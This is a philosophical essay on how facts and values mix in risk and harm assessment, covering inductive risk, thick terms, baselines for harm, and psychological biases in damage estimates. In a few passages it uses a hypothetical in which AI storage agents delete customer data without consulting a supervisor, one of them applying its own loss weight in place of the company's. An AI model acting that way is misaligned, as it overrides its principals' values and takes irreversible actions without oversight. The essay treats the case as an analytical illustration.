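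Richard Jeffrey, in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses* (1956), rejected Rudner's first step. He thought scientists should report how probable hypotheses are, rather than accept or reject them. A laboratory could report a 97 percent probability that a drug is safe and leave the decision to others. A hospital that required 99 percent would refuse the drug, while a vet who required 90 percent would use it. This is very useful in practice because the laboratory may not know who will read its report, and a verdict of "safe" or "unsafe" could not suit both the hospital and the vet.

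Rudner had anticipated this reply and answered that a scientist who reports a probability of 97 percent has accepted a hypothesis about the probability. Heather Douglas gave a concrete example of the problem in *Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (2000). In an experiment published in 1978, researchers had fed rats dioxin, a toxic industrial by-product, and prepared slides of their livers. Pathologists evaluated the same slides for the original study and again in 1980 and 1990. Some slides were hard to classify, and the three evaluations produced different counts of rats with tumours.

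Suppose a pathologist has slides from 50 rats, of which 10 clearly show cancer, 30 clearly don't and 10 are borderline (the numbers are invented). Classifying the borderline slides as cancer gives a rate of 40 percent, and classifying them as benign gives 20 percent. Counting them as cancer makes a false alarm more likely, which could lead to needless regulation, while counting them as benign makes it more likely that real cancers are missed, which could leave people exposed to a dangerous chemical. The pathologist can't avoid this choice by reporting a probability, as Jeffrey recommends, because the probability will be calculated from slides that have already been classified.

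### Can assessors leave the choice to someone else?

In *Null Hypothesis Testing ≠ Scientific Inference* (2019), MacGillivray defends value-neutral risk assessment against this argument. He accepts that people need values to decide which risks to study, how to evaluate the consequences and what to do about them, and he calls the idea that risk analysis as a whole can do without values "ludicrous". But he thinks that when assessors weigh evidence, choose models and estimate quantities, they should aim only to match reality.

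He mainly objects that the argument from inductive risk represents assessment as a series of yes-or-no verdicts on hypotheses, whereas assessors mostly estimate how large a risk is and how uncertain they are about it. Uncertainty about the probabilities themselves doesn't worry him. An assessor who thinks a chance is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.3 can combine these into a probability of 0.2, and she can also say how much she expects new evidence to change that figure. Where she has to choose between methods, she can use several and show how the result varies. In the example with the slides, she would report both 20 and 40 percent for use in a formal decision analysis in which somebody else had stated how bad each error would be.

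MacGillivray also asks what authority scientists have to decide which errors society should prefer. Nobody elected them to do so, and as a group they are unrepresentative of the public. Many assessors also have little freedom to choose, because legal rules and official guidelines specify which models to use and how to rank different kinds of evidence. He admits that this only moves the problem to the institutions that write the rules, which then have to consider the consequences of error, but he thinks they are better placed to do so than an individual analyst.

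In their reply, *Inductive Risk, Science, and Values*, Hicks, Magnus and Wright (2019) argue that the problem is much broader than hypothesis testing. Assessors want to give informative answers and also to avoid mistakes, and these aims conflict. A cancer rate of "20 to 40 percent" is less likely to be wrong than "30 percent" but is also less informative, and "0 to 100 percent" can't be wrong but is useless. An assessor who reports a range must decide how wide to make it. If she uses several models, she must decide which ones and how many, and before that, which data are good enough to count as evidence. Formal methods help with some of these decisions, but Hicks and colleagues deny that any method can settle all of them.

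Hicks and colleagues also have a good answer to the question of authority. The values in an assessment needn't be the assessor's own, since she could use those of the public or its representatives, such as an environmental agency's legal duty to protect health. But they concede that the methods for this need more work. As Douglas had observed, even *Understanding Risk*, which emphasizes public discussion, did not address how much evidence is sufficient or how much uncertainty is acceptable. Hicks and colleagues compare the task to getting informed consent from participants in medical research, where institutions developed training, guidelines and review boards because individual researchers found the principle hard to apply.

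Their argument seems to me to succeed against the claim that an assessor can hand over *every* choice between errors.

The choice doesn't always matter much. If a company has a complete list of the customers on a storage volume, any sensible method of counting will give the same number. Hicks and colleagues also say that an analyst who makes such a trade-off appeals to a set of values, "or at least" aligns herself with one, but the two are different. Someone who runs three models because she has no time for a fourth may make a missed danger more likely without judging that missed dangers matter less than false alarms. Whatever led her to an estimate, it is still wrong if the world turns out differently, and this is the part of MacGillivray's position that holds up best.

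However, inductive risk complicates the difference between misjudged stakes and misweighted values. In the earlier example, Agent A expected 10 customers to lose their records when the true number was 100. Suppose it had clear evidence for 10 customers and incomplete evidence for the other 90, whom it left out because it considered overlooking a customer no worse than asking its supervisor a needless question. Its prediction was then wrong because it gave too little weight to overlooking a customer. A complete list would have prevented this deletion, but Agent A would probably make the same kind of mistake the next time its evidence was incomplete.

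### Stating the values as a condition

In *Hypothetical value judgements* (2024), the philosopher Gerhard Schurz offers a way for experts to give useful advice without recommending values of their own. He starts from the sociologist Max Weber's 1917 point that scientists can study people's values without sharing them. "The council thinks that one injury is as bad as ten days of closure" is a factual claim about the council. An engineer can use it in a calculation even if she thinks the council is heartless.

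Schurz accepts that values influence which questions scientists investigate and what people do with the answers, but he wants to keep them out of the stage between, when scientists justify their findings. A drug company's commercial interests may explain why researchers ask which antidepressants work best, but he argues that once the question is precise, the best method of answering it doesn't depend on those interests. The study could even disappoint the company by showing that the drugs do little for some kinds of depression. Hicks and colleagues would presumably answer that few questions are precise enough to settle every choice of method.

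Schurz wants experts to phrase their recommendations as *hypothetical value statements*. The expert establishes that a means is necessary for an end, or is the best way to reach it, and concludes that *if* someone accepts the end as valuable, the means is valuable too. Showing that the means would work isn't enough, since breaking through a wall would let fresh air into a room, but so would opening a window. The expert must also describe the side effects, so that people can judge whether the end is worth them. Schurz complains that experts often failed to do this during the Covid-19 pandemic.

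He also points out that "optimal" is an evaluative word, so an expert who calls something the optimal means must include the standard for comparing costs and benefits in the condition. The same would work for "severe". In the earlier example, the bridge's collapse would kill 2 people and send 3,000 commuters on a detour. An engineer could say, "If a death counts for 1,000 points, a commuter's detour for 0.1, and anything above 2,000 points is severe, then the collapse would be severe." The total is 2,300, so the statement is correct. A councillor who gives no weight to detours can accept it and still deny that the collapse would be severe, because her total is 2,000, which is not above the threshold.

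Statements of this form would also have helped the supervisor of the two storage agents. Agent A would have reported that the severity was 10 if each customer counted for 1 point, which was false. Agent B would have reported that the severity was 10 if each customer counted for 0.1 points, which was true, but the supervisor could have seen the 0.1 and objected before the agent deleted anything.

Schurz thinks the same method can deal with inductive risk. A pathologist could report that borderline slides should count as cancer if missing a cancer is ten times as bad as a false alarm, and also give the result if the two errors are equally bad. This is practical for one or two important choices. But an assessment with fifty such choices, each with only two options, has more than a quadrillion possible combinations, so the assessor will have to choose the few that the council sees.

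## Whether "harm" and "severe" can be split into description and evaluation

Schurz's method requires an engineer to describe the losses first and attach weights to them afterwards. This is easy with deaths and detours, but harder with a sentence such as "If the bridge falls, the old people on the far bank will be neglected." Calling them "neglected" predicts something about their lives, but most people would use the word only if they thought somebody ought to look after them.

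Philosophers call words that both describe and evaluate *thick terms*, a label from Bernard Williams's *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). Standard examples are "cruel", "selfish" and "courageous". "Bad" and "wrong" are thin terms. Someone who hears that an act was wrong learns very little about what happened, but a selfish act must involve a person putting her own interests ahead of other people's. If "harm" and "severe" are thick terms, it may be impossible to separate the description from the evaluation.

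### The outsider argument

R. M. Hare and Simon Blackburn hold that a thick term combines a description with an attitude. For example, calling a remark "rude" describes it as giving offence through a lack of respect and expresses disapproval. Someone who thought good manners were a waste of time could keep the description and drop the disapproval. Blackburn thinks we need this split to criticise how people use such words. When men call grown women "cute", he says, they respond with admiration or desire to an infantile, unthreatening appearance. A critic must be able to identify the appearance and deny that it deserves admiration.

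Williams, John McDowell and Hilary Putnam reject the split. They accept that cruel acts have features anyone can describe, but they deny that any description free of the evaluation would pick out the same acts. McDowell gave the best-known argument for this in 1981. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* reconstructs it in three steps, which for "cruel" would be:

1. If "cruel" consists of a neutral description that fits exactly the cruel acts, plus a condemnation of them, then someone could learn to identify cruel acts from the description alone, without understanding why people condemn them.
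2. Nobody could learn this.
3. "Cruel" therefore does not consist of such a description plus a condemnation.

The second step depends on a hypothetical outsider who cannot enter into a community's values, even in imagination. He studies the acts its members call cruel, such as beating a dog, mocking a stammer and promising a lonely man a visit that will never happen. Causing pain can't be what they have in common, because dentists also cause pain and the lonely man is happy until the visitor fails to arrive. McDowell thinks the outsider can't tell whether a new case resembles these acts unless he understands what people find objectionable about cruelty.

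The argument also applies to severity. Suppose a hospital clerk has to sort incident reports into severe and minor. He doesn't know why the staff care about these incidents, but he notices that every incident they called severe last year involved a death, a lasting injury or a loss of more than €100,000. Then somebody publishes the therapy notes of 900 patients. Nobody dies or falls ill, and the hospital loses no money. The staff call the incident severe at once, but by the clerk's rule it is minor. He could add "published therapy notes" to his list, but that wouldn't help him classify the next new kind of incident.

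### What the argument leaves standing

McDowell's target was non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgments mainly express attitudes rather than beliefs. Blomberg (2007), in *Disentangling The Thick Concept Argument*, replies that McDowell's argument assumes too much about what non-cognitivists must accept. Blackburn, for instance, can say that people's attitudes influence which acts they group together. An outsider without those attitudes could not then predict the grouping, as McDowell thinks.

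Other philosophers accept that the outsider would fail but still think the two components are distinct. Stephan Burton suggested in 1992 that "selfish" means something like "bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself first". Eating one's own lunch is an instance of putting oneself first, but it normally isn't bad. An outsider who knew only the descriptive part would therefore call far too many acts selfish.

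Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka developed a similar idea in 2009. On their analysis, to call a distribution of goods "just" is to say that it is good and that it has certain features that make any distribution good. The definition doesn't name those features, so an egalitarian and a libertarian can both use the word correctly while disagreeing about what they are. The outsider can't tell which distributions the egalitarian will call just until he knows which features she values.

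This analysis fits "severe harm" well. A severe harm would be an event that is very bad for someone because of certain kinds and amounts of loss, which the phrase doesn't specify. The hospital clerk fails because he doesn't know which losses the staff consider bad, or how bad, so he lacks the weights, $w$, in the severity formula. But he can still predict how many patients' notes will be published and who is likely to read them. So even if McDowell is right that nobody could replace the word "severe" with a neutral description, people may still be able to separate the prediction from the weighing in a particular case.

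Someone might also challenge the second step. Perhaps cruel acts share a neutral pattern that an outsider could discover by careful study, just as people discovered that water is H₂O by studying it rather than by thinking about the word "water". McDowell's defenders think no such pattern exists. This is difficult to prove, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that philosophers have a poor record of capturing thick terms in neutral language.

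### Is the evaluation part of the meaning?

Pekka Väyrynen disagrees with both sides, which usually treat the evaluation as part of what a thick term means. He thinks speakers convey it because people normally use the word against a background of shared approval or disapproval, which the speaker takes for granted.

His evidence comes from words that some people find objectionable, such as "chaste". Someone who sees nothing good in sexual restraint will be reluctant to say "Isolde is chaste", and also reluctant to say "Isolde isn't chaste" or ask "Is Isolde chaste?", although neither of the last two attributes chastity to Isolde. If "chaste" simply meant "good for showing sexual restraint", it is hard to see why the denial and the question would still suggest approval of restraint.

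Speakers can also set the evaluation aside. A person can say that this year's carnival was fun but not lewd, and that she hopes next year's will be lewd, without criticising next year's. But this doesn't always work, since "That was cruel, and not bad in any way" sounds like a contradiction. Defenders of the more common view, that the evaluation is part of the meaning, rely on examples like this. They can also explain "chaste" with Brent Kyle's suggestion that people who reject the value think *nothing* is chaste, and so avoid sentences that imply Isolde might be.

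These tests give a fairly clear result for "harm". "The new bakery harmed the old one, and a good thing too" makes sense, so calling something a harm does not imply that it was bad overall. But "The fall harmed him but wasn't bad for him in any way" sounds contradictory. Calling something a harm therefore seems to evaluate it as bad *for* the person or business harmed. "Severe" on its own may contain even less evaluation, since a judge can pass a severe sentence that everyone thinks is right, but a "severe harm" is very bad for somebody.

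Some descriptions seem to settle this evaluation by themselves. Philippa Foot argued in 1958 that anyone who accepts that a remark gives offence by showing a lack of respect must also accept that it is rude, so a factual premise leads to an evaluative conclusion. Similarly, it would be very strange to accept that a man lost both legs in an accident but deny that the accident harmed him. Critics answer that by Foot's reasoning, anyone who accepts that a dance is an overt sexual display would have to call it lewd and so condemn it, which many people refuse to do. Losing both legs is a more convincing case than the rude remark or the lewd dance. But even if Foot's reasoning holds for that case, the description establishes only that the man was harmed, which leaves open whether his loss was worse than going blind.

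Väyrynen's view wouldn't help with that comparison either. If he is right, we can separate the evaluation from the word "severe" quite easily, but somebody still has to judge how bad each loss is.

### Harmed compared with what?

Even when nobody disputes the facts, whether someone was harmed can depend on the baseline. Suppose Maria earns €2,000 a month. Her manager decides to raise her pay to €2,300 but leaves before signing the papers, and his successor raises it to €2,100. Men who do the same job earn €2,500, and the law requires equal pay. Whether the new manager harmed Maria depends on whether her new pay is compared with what she earned before, what her first manager had decided to pay her, or what the law entitles her to.

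| Baseline | Monthly pay at the baseline | Effect of paying her €2,100 |
|---|---|---|
| How she fared before | €2,000 | Gain of €100 |
| What would have happened | €2,300 | Loss of €200 |
| What the company owed her | €2,500 | Loss of €400 |

Legal philosophers disagree about which comparison determines whether someone has been harmed. Placani (2017), in *When the Risk of Harm Harms*, mentions two of the main candidates. Joel Feinberg's "counterfactual test" compares the person's condition with what it would have been otherwise, while the "historical worsening test" compares it with what it was before. Stephen Perry defended the historical worsening test in 2003.

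Each test has awkward cases. Suppose two people independently set out to poison a man, and the first kills him, but the second would have done so otherwise. The counterfactual test implies that the first poisoner did not harm him. The historical test avoids this mistake, since the man was alive before and is now dead. But it implies that a nurse does no harm if she throws away medicine that would have cured a paralysed patient, because he is no worse off than he was before. Most people would say that she harmed him terribly.

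A third baseline is what others owe a person, and it handles both cases correctly. The poisoner owed the man not to kill him, and the nurse owed the patient his medicine. Feinberg argued in *Harm to Others* (1984) that the criminal law should be concerned with setbacks to people's interests that also wrong them. Placani similarly treats harm as a setback to *legitimate* interests. Outside criminal law, however, this baseline excludes too much. If a shopkeeper goes bankrupt because a better shop opens across the road, nobody has denied him anything he had a right to, but it would be odd to say he hasn't suffered a harm.

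Maria's old pay is easy to check on her payslip. The €2,300 is an estimate of what she would have been paid, and it could be wrong because the first manager might have changed his mind. The €2,500 comes from comparing her pay with her colleagues' and reading the law, but in a country without an equal-pay law, people would have to decide what the company *morally* owed her. Her payslip can't settle which of the three figures to use. A court has good reason to use €2,300 if it wants to compensate her for the missed raise, or €2,500 if it is enforcing equal pay.

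Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, in *Quantifying Harm*, make the dependence on a baseline explicit. They are computer scientists and philosophers who want a definition of harm that AI systems and regulators could use in calculations. If an action caused an outcome, their measure of the harm is

$$\text{harm} = \max(0, \min(d, u') - u)$$

Here $u$ is the utility of the outcome, or how good it is for the person, and $u'$ is the utility of the outcome that a different action would have caused. The *default utility*, $d$, is a level below which an outcome can count as harmful. If several other actions were available, the harm is the highest figure that any of them gives.

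If Maria's utility is her pay in euros, and the new manager could have paid her up to €2,300, then a default of €2,000 gives $2{,}000 - 2{,}100 = -100$, which the formula counts as zero harm. A default of €2,500 gives a harm of $2{,}300 - 2{,}100 = 200$. With the same default, the harm would be 400 if he could have paid the full €2,500. The manager's options are a matter of fact, but somebody has to choose the default.

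The choice of default can change what a doctor should do. In an example from Beckers and colleagues, a patient can take medication, which keeps him stable at a utility of 0.5, or have surgery, which either cures him completely (1) or kills him (0). Suppose the chance of dying is 10 percent. If the default is full health (1), the medication does a harm of 0.5 and the surgery an expected harm of 0.1, so the surgery is less harmful. But if the patient has got used to living with the medication, Beckers and colleagues think 0.5 is a reasonable default. The medication then does no harm and the surgery an expected harm of 0.05, so the medication is less harmful, even though the medical predictions are the same.

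Two formal definitions of harm can also give different figures for how many people a treatment harms, even when the people using them agree about who will live or die. Suppose a disease kills half of untreated patients. One treatment cures 60 percent of patients and has no effect on the rest, while another cures 80 percent and kills the rest. Either way, 80 percent survive. Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022) compare each treatment with doing nothing and calculate that the first harms nobody and the second harms 10 percent of patients. On the definition that Beckers and colleagues use, the figures are 16 and 20 percent.

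Beckers and colleagues defend their choices of default by showing that these match people's intuitions about examples, and they call for empirical and philosophical work on what should determine a default. The philosopher Ben Bradley was less hopeful, writing in 2012 that harm was a "Frankensteinian jumble" and that we should replace it with better-behaved notions. In Maria's case, we can easily leave out the word "harm" without losing any information by saying that she earns €100 more than before, €200 less than her old manager intended and €400 less than the law requires. But a court awarding damages needs one number, and a company that has promised to "do no harm" needs to know whether it has kept its promise.

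### Risk and safety

The philosopher Niklas Möller has argued that "risk" and "safety" are thick terms too. He contrasts them with body mass index, a person's weight divided by the square of her height. Doctors think an index above 25 is bad for a person's health, but people can calculate the index without sharing this opinion. Möller thinks that with safety, people make evaluations while working out how safe something is, before they ask whether it is safe enough.

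One of Möller's examples asks whether it is safer to travel between two cities by car or by plane when many of the car crashes are suicides. Suppose, using invented numbers, that there are 10 deaths per million trips by car, 4 of them suicides, and 8 per million trips by plane, none of them suicides. Flying is safer if we count every death, but driving is safer, by 6 deaths to 8, if we leave out the suicides. A deliberate crash can be physically identical to an accidental one, so the reason for leaving it out must come from a view about what we want to know when we ask whether a road is safe. Möller also thinks it is debatable whether a new nuclear plant is safer if it lowers total expected harm but puts a few workers in far more danger.

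Examples like these are good evidence against the idea that "safer" just means "fewer expected deaths". They are weaker evidence that nobody can separate the facts from the values in a given comparison. An analyst can write "excluding suicides" at the top of her table, and anyone can then check her count. McDowell's supporters could reply that she will soon meet a case her rule doesn't settle, such as a drunk man who drove at 200 kilometres an hour and didn't much care whether he survived. To classify him, she would have to remember why she excluded suicides. That seems right, but it means only that she has to make another evaluation, which she can also write down.

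Hansson (2010) argues in *Risk: objective or subjective, facts or values* that statements about risk contain both facts and values, and that the task is to identify these components and understand how they are combined. In "Driving is safer than flying", for example, the death counts are factual, but the decisions to leave out suicides, to compare trips rather than kilometres and to ignore injuries depend partly on what someone thinks is important. Hansson rejects both the view that physical facts alone determine a risk and the view that risk is a social construction that doesn't depend on physical facts. He thinks both are failed attempts to simplify a complicated concept.

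Hansson's task is harder when the losses have less in common. *Philosophical issues related to risks and values* raises the question of whether risks to human health can be compared with risks to the environment. An analyst can describe a hundred cases of asthma and a drained wetland quite neutrally, but has no neutral way to measure them on the same scale.

### Mixed claims

In *Can the Science of Well-Being Be Objective?* (2018), the philosopher Anna Alexandrova calls a hypothesis *mixed* if it is an empirical claim about causes or statistics, but at least one of its terms can be defined only by making a value judgment. "Night shifts severely harm nurses" is a mixed hypothesis. To test it, researchers must first decide whether broken sleep, a failed marriage or missed evenings with one's children count as severe harms. Once they have decided, they could still find that the claim is false,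 because nurses on night shifts might do just as well as their colleagues.

Researchers could avoid the value judgment by studying only how many minutes of sleep the nurses lose. But a health minister who wants to know whether night shifts harm nurses would then have to work out the most important part for herself, which is whether losing that sleep harms them. Alexandrova thinks scientists should keep mixed claims, but guard against overlooking the values in their definitions and against imposing controversial values on everyone else.

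She proposes that researchers first make the value judgments in their measures explicit, then check whether the result holds under the different values that people reasonably disagree about. If it doesn't, they should consult the people concerned, including those whose lives the research is about. The finding that Denver's new police bullet was better than the old one would pass this check, because every set of positive weights favoured the new bullet. The estimated burden of blindness would fail, because it depended heavily on how researchers obtained the weights.

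A result that passes the check is objective in the sense that it doesn't depend on one researcher's values, but the values behind it may still be wrong. A panel of nurses and managers might agree that missed evenings hardly matter only because they are all used to missing them. Still, the check is better than one researcher settling the question alone without realizing it.

### Making an evaluation and reporting one

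"Most people would call this a severe harm" is a factual claim, like the engineer's statement about what the council thinks, and a survey could show it to be false. Hare pointed out in *The Language of Morals* (1952) that speakers sometimes use evaluative words to report other people's evaluations, as if the words were in inverted commas. An atheist who tells a visitor that it would be "sinful" to work on Sunday in this village may only be warning him that the neighbours would disapprove.

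People often use "severe" to report someone else's classification without putting the word in inverted commas. A safety officer who writes it on a form may be condemning what happened, or she may mean only that the company's manual puts it in category four. One way to tell is to ask whether she would change her answer if the manual changed. She would have to if she was reporting the manual's category, whereas if she was making her own evaluation, she could say that the new manual was mistaken.

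People can be good at one of these tasks and bad at the other. A confidence trickster may know exactly what his victims would call cruel, and not care. Likewise, in the earlier example of the deleted storage volume, Agent B could have known that its company counted each customer's lost records as 1 point, and even predicted its supervisor's anger, but still used a weight of 0.1 in its own decision. A different agent might use 0.1 because it mistakenly believes that this is the company's weight. This mistake is about what other people value, and showing the agent the company's instructions would correct it.

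Many philosophers, including the moral realist McDowell, think evaluations can be true or false, though the argument so far may seem to assume they can't. If these philosophers are right, and it is true that a customer's lost records count for 1 point, then Agent B's weight of 0.1 would express a false belief, just as Agent A's estimate of 10 customers did.

The two errors would still differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a gap between "is" and "ought" can exist even if values are a special kind of fact. The usual reason is Hume's Law, the principle that no set of purely non-evaluative premises entails an evaluative conclusion, except in trivial cases. An accurate list of customers could therefore correct Agent A but not Agent B, because showing that 0.1 was false would require a premise about how much losing one's records matters.

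## How moral reactions alter estimates of damage

According to Hume's Law, facts alone don't entail an evaluation. An evaluation alone doesn't establish the facts either, since nobody can calculate how many dollars a farmer lost from his neighbour's despicable behaviour. But psychologists have found that people's estimates of a loss often shift with their opinion of whoever or whatever caused it. The severity formula has separate terms for the predicted losses, $L$, and the weights, $w$, but people using it don't always estimate the losses independently of the weights.

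### The same bill, added up twice

In *Intentional Harms Are Worse, Even When They're Not*, Ames and Fiske (2013) gave people a story about a profit-sharing company whose chief executive made a bad investment that cost employees part of their pay. Some readers learned that he had made an honest mistake, and others that he had lost the money on purpose because he thought it would make his staff work harder. In both versions, the employees worried about their debts, postponed family holidays and saw their credit ratings dip. Readers who thought he had done it on purpose still rated the harm higher. Scientific American's *A "Blame Bias" Distorts Our Judgment* reports a difference of 39 percent in a sample of 80 people.

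A sceptic could object that these readers were answering a moral question, since calling something a harm already evaluates it. Another of the experiments is less open to this objection. Participants read about farmers whose crops were destroyed when their river dried up. Some read that too little rain had fallen, and others that a landowner had diverted the water to ruin the farmers. Participants then had to add up seven costs, such as $80 for medical supplies, which appeared on a screen in quick succession.

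*Budgets and Biases*, from the Association for Psychological Science, reports that participants who blamed the weather estimated the damage at $2,753 on average, about 4 percent below the correct total of $2,862. Those who blamed the landowner estimated it at about $5,100, which was 78 percent too high.

Ames and Fiske also paid people for accurate answers and gave them a separate box for punitive damages, the extra money a court can award to punish someone. Neither change removed the bias, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Intent to Harm*. This matters for courts because they expect jurors to assess compensation for a loss separately from punishment.

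Ames and Fiske propose that people exaggerate the damage because they want to blame the culprit and build a case against him. In their statistical analysis, this wish fully accounted for the effect of intention on damage estimates. They later tried to measure the wish more directly, with methods from animal research, in *Perceived intent motivates people to magnify observed harms* (2015).

These figures may make the size of the effect look more certain than it is. The samples were small, and published effects often shrink in replications. Holzmeister, Johannesson and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the replicability of online experiments selected by a decision market*, repeated 26 online experiments, including one from Ames and Fiske's 2015 paper. Fourteen gave a statistically significant result in the original direction. Across all 26, the effects averaged 45 percent of their original size,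 though individual results varied widely.

The participants only had to report $L$, so if the effect is real, their moral judgments changed the wrong term in the formula. Someone who despises the landowner may reasonably want him punished more heavily. She may even think that a deliberately ruined crop should count for more than one lost to drought, which would mean a higher $w$.

### Could intention be evidence of more damage?

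People who expect a deliberate act to do more damage may have learned this from experience. Someone who wants to hurt a family can burn the photographs they care about most, while a storm destroys whatever is in its way. Victims also suffer from knowing that somebody meant to hurt them, and that person may do it again. If we know only that one of two losses was intended, it is reasonable to guess that it was the larger one.

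Gonzalez, Jung and Critcher found a related pattern in *Responsibility Amplifies Empathic Forecasts*. Participants expected pleasant and unpleasant videos to affect other people more strongly if the participants had chosen the videos than if a computer had picked them at random. The researchers started partly from the idea that people extend connections that hold in everyday life to cases where they don't, which would make this expectation a good rule of thumb applied too widely.

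Ames and Fiske's designs rule out much of the rational explanation. In the company story, the employees never learned about the bad investment or the motive behind it, so they couldn't have felt betrayed. Readers might still have expected such a man to cheat his staff again and counted that in their general rating of harm. But the correct answer to the addition task depended only on the seven costs, so hurt feelings, future sabotage and damage missing from the list were irrelevant.

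This design doesn't rule out one version of the rational explanation. The costs appeared quickly, and anyone who lost track had to guess. A person who believes that saboteurs usually do more damage than dry weather could sensibly guess a higher total in the landowner case. Paying her to be accurate wouldn't change that, because she would expect the higher guess to be more accurate. Nor would the box for punitive damages, though it does count against the idea that people inflated the total only because they had nowhere else to express their disapproval.

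Guessing probably doesn't explain the whole excess. The drought group's average was close to the truth, which suggests that people could follow the list reasonably well, although individual errors may have cancelled out. Letting participants see the list while they added would test this, since nobody would need to guess.

### When an act seems wrong in itself

Moral views also affect what people believe an act will achieve. Liu and Ditto (2013), in *What Dilemma?*, studied cases in which an act seems wrong in itself but might have good results, such as the trolley problem, in which someone can save several people from a runaway trolley only by doing something that kills another person. Philosophers fix the consequences so that everybody has to face the conflict between the act's wrongness and its good results. But someone who hates the idea of pushing a man in front of the trolley can avoid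 that conflict by doubting that his body would stop the trolley.

Liu and Ditto found that the more immoral people judged an act to be, apart from its consequences, the less benefit they expected from it. The pattern appeared in variants of the trolley problem and in real disputes. The Cultural Cognition Project's *Motivated consequentialist reasoning* mentions one of these disputes, about stem cell research, in its discussion of the paper.

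This kind of correlation could also arise because beliefs about consequences shape moral judgments. Someone may think executions are wrong because she believes they don't deter murderers, even if a questionnaire asks her to set the consequences aside. Liu and Ditto therefore also had people read essays arguing that capital punishment was inherently moral or immoral. The essays contained no information about its drawbacks or benefits, but they changed what readers believed about both.

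The essays are better evidence than the correlation that moral reactions alter factual estimates. We often call acts wrong because such acts tend to turn out badly, so it may be reasonable for someone who knows nothing else about an act to treat its wrongness as some evidence about its results. But an essay about whether the state may ever take a life gives a reader hardly any reason to change her estimate of the murder rate.

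Pacific Standard's *Red 'Facts,' Blue 'Facts'* reports that Liu and Ditto found this pattern especially among people with strong moral convictions who considered themselves well informed. In *What is right is right*, Ringel, Rodriguez and Ditto call the process "factualization", meaning that people construct factual-sounding justifications for moral evaluations they already hold.

Some people may even see nothing wrong with letting moral reactions alter their estimates. According to the three studies in *Morality justifies motivated reasoning in the folk ethics of belief*, people treat moral considerations as legitimate grounds for believing things the evidence doesn't support. They might think, for example, that a man ought to believe in his friend's innocence out of loyalty. If an assessor thinks this way about a victim or a colleague, telling her to be objective may not change her estimate.

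### Liking something makes it seem safer

In the examples so far, disapproval has made harms look larger or benefits smaller, but approval can also make harms look smaller, which matters more for explaining why people underestimate them. *The Affect Heuristic in Judgments of Risks and Benefits* (Finucane, Alhakami and colleagues, 2000) argues that people often judge a technology by their overall good or bad feeling about it, which psychologists call "affect". This is easier than working out its risks and benefits one by one. If people do judge this way, anything that improves their overall feeling should also make the technology seem less dangerous.

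Finucane and colleagues asked 54 psychology students in Western Australia to rate the risks and benefits of 23 things, such as cars and chemical plants. About half the students had only 5.2 seconds for each rating. The researchers expected hurried students to rely more on their feelings, so that those who saw more benefit in something would also see less risk in it. The average correlation between the two ratings was −0.12 without a time limit and −0.37 with one. For alcoholic drinks, it was 0.07 without the limit and −0.71 with it, but each group had fewer than thirty students, so the figures for single items are not very reliable.

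The other experiment involved just over 200 students at the University of Oregon. They rated nuclear power, natural gas and food preservatives, read a short text about each, and rated them again. Each student read about only one of four things: high risks, low risks, high benefits or low benefits. One text described nuclear power's federal inspectors and good safety record. The average rating of risk fell from 7.48 to 6.61 on a ten-point scale, and the average rating of benefit rose from 5.25 to 6.02, although the text mentioned no benefits.

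In ten of the twelve combinations of three technologies and four kinds of text, the average rating of whichever quality the text had not addressed, risk or benefit, moved in the direction the affect heuristic predicts. Individual students were less consistent. The texts had their intended direct effect in 331 of 657 cases. In those 331, the other rating moved as predicted 45 percent of the time, moved the opposite way 23 percent and otherwise stayed the same. *Risky Therefore Not Beneficial* reports two larger replication studies with a stricter analysis, which again found a strong negative relationship between judgments of risk and benefit.

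This result is particularly hard to explain as rational. Finucane and colleagues argue that risks and benefits tend to rise together in the real world, because societies prohibit things that are both dangerous and useless. So someone who learns that a widely used technology is very beneficial should, if anything, suspect that it is *more* dangerous than she had thought.

It is harder to dismiss the possibility that students who were asked how risky nuclear power was answered how risky it was *on balance*, after subtracting its benefits. That would explain why they lowered their ratings after reading about cheap electricity, even if their expectations about accidents hadn't changed. Finucane and colleagues say that their studies don't rule this out, though the effect of time pressure counts against it, since subtracting takes time. Asking students how many people nuclear power would kill in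 the next ten years would have made the experiment clearer.

### Agreeing about outrage but not about money

Even people who share an evaluation may express it in very different dollar amounts. In *Shared outrage and erratic awards*, Kahneman, Schkade and Sunstein (1998) asked people eligible for jury service to consider personal injury cases and judge how outrageous the defendant's actions were, how severe the punishment should be and how many dollars in punitive damages the defendant should pay. People largely agreed about the outrage and the punishment, but their dollar awards were erratic. So were the awards of "synthetic juries" formed by combining individual answers.

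Suppose two jurors both rate three cases at 2, 4 and 6 on a six-point scale of outrage. One awards $20,000, $40,000 and $60,000, and the other awards $1 million, $2 million and $3 million (the numbers are invented). They agree on which case is worst and on the proportions between the cases, but a defendant would pay fifty times as much under the second juror for the same act. The awards can differ this much because a dollar scale has no upper limit and nobody has told the jurors what dollar amount corresponds to each rating.

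The disability weights had a similar problem and needed extra questions to fix the ends of their scale. In the severity formula, multiplying every weight by fifty leaves the ranking of harms unchanged. But it can greatly change which actions trigger a rule with a threshold, such as one that requires asking a person before doing anything with a severity above 50.

Punitive damages are meant to punish, not to estimate a loss, so this experiment does not show that moral judgment affects predictions. Nor does it prove that the jurors agreed as closely as their ratings suggest, since two people who both choose the highest point on a short scale may have very different degrees of outrage in mind. Still, the difficulty extends beyond punishment and beyond amateurs. Wissler, Hart and Saks reported in 1999 that the awards recommended by laypeople, judges and lawyers varied more than their ratings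 of the injuries' severity.

Jurors deciding compensation may also have to predict how an injury will affect someone for the rest of her life. *From Meaning to Money* lists this uncertainty alongside the lack of guidance, the open-ended scale, and losses such as pain, which have no obvious price. Two jurors can therefore award different sums because they expect the injury to have different effects, give different weight to pain, or have different ideas of what a large award is.

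### Asking for the losses first

If a form asks only "How severe would this be, from 1 to 10?", the answer can combine a forecast, a set of weights, an opinion of the culprit and a personal idea of what 10 means. A reader can't separate these if the answer is just an 8. An assessor could instead ask for the number of deaths, weeks in hospital and days without a bridge, and leave the weighing until later, as in Denver. Errors are hard to find in a single rating because there is no list to check it against. With a list, they are easier to see, as when a claim of $5,100 is set beside costs that add up to $2,862.

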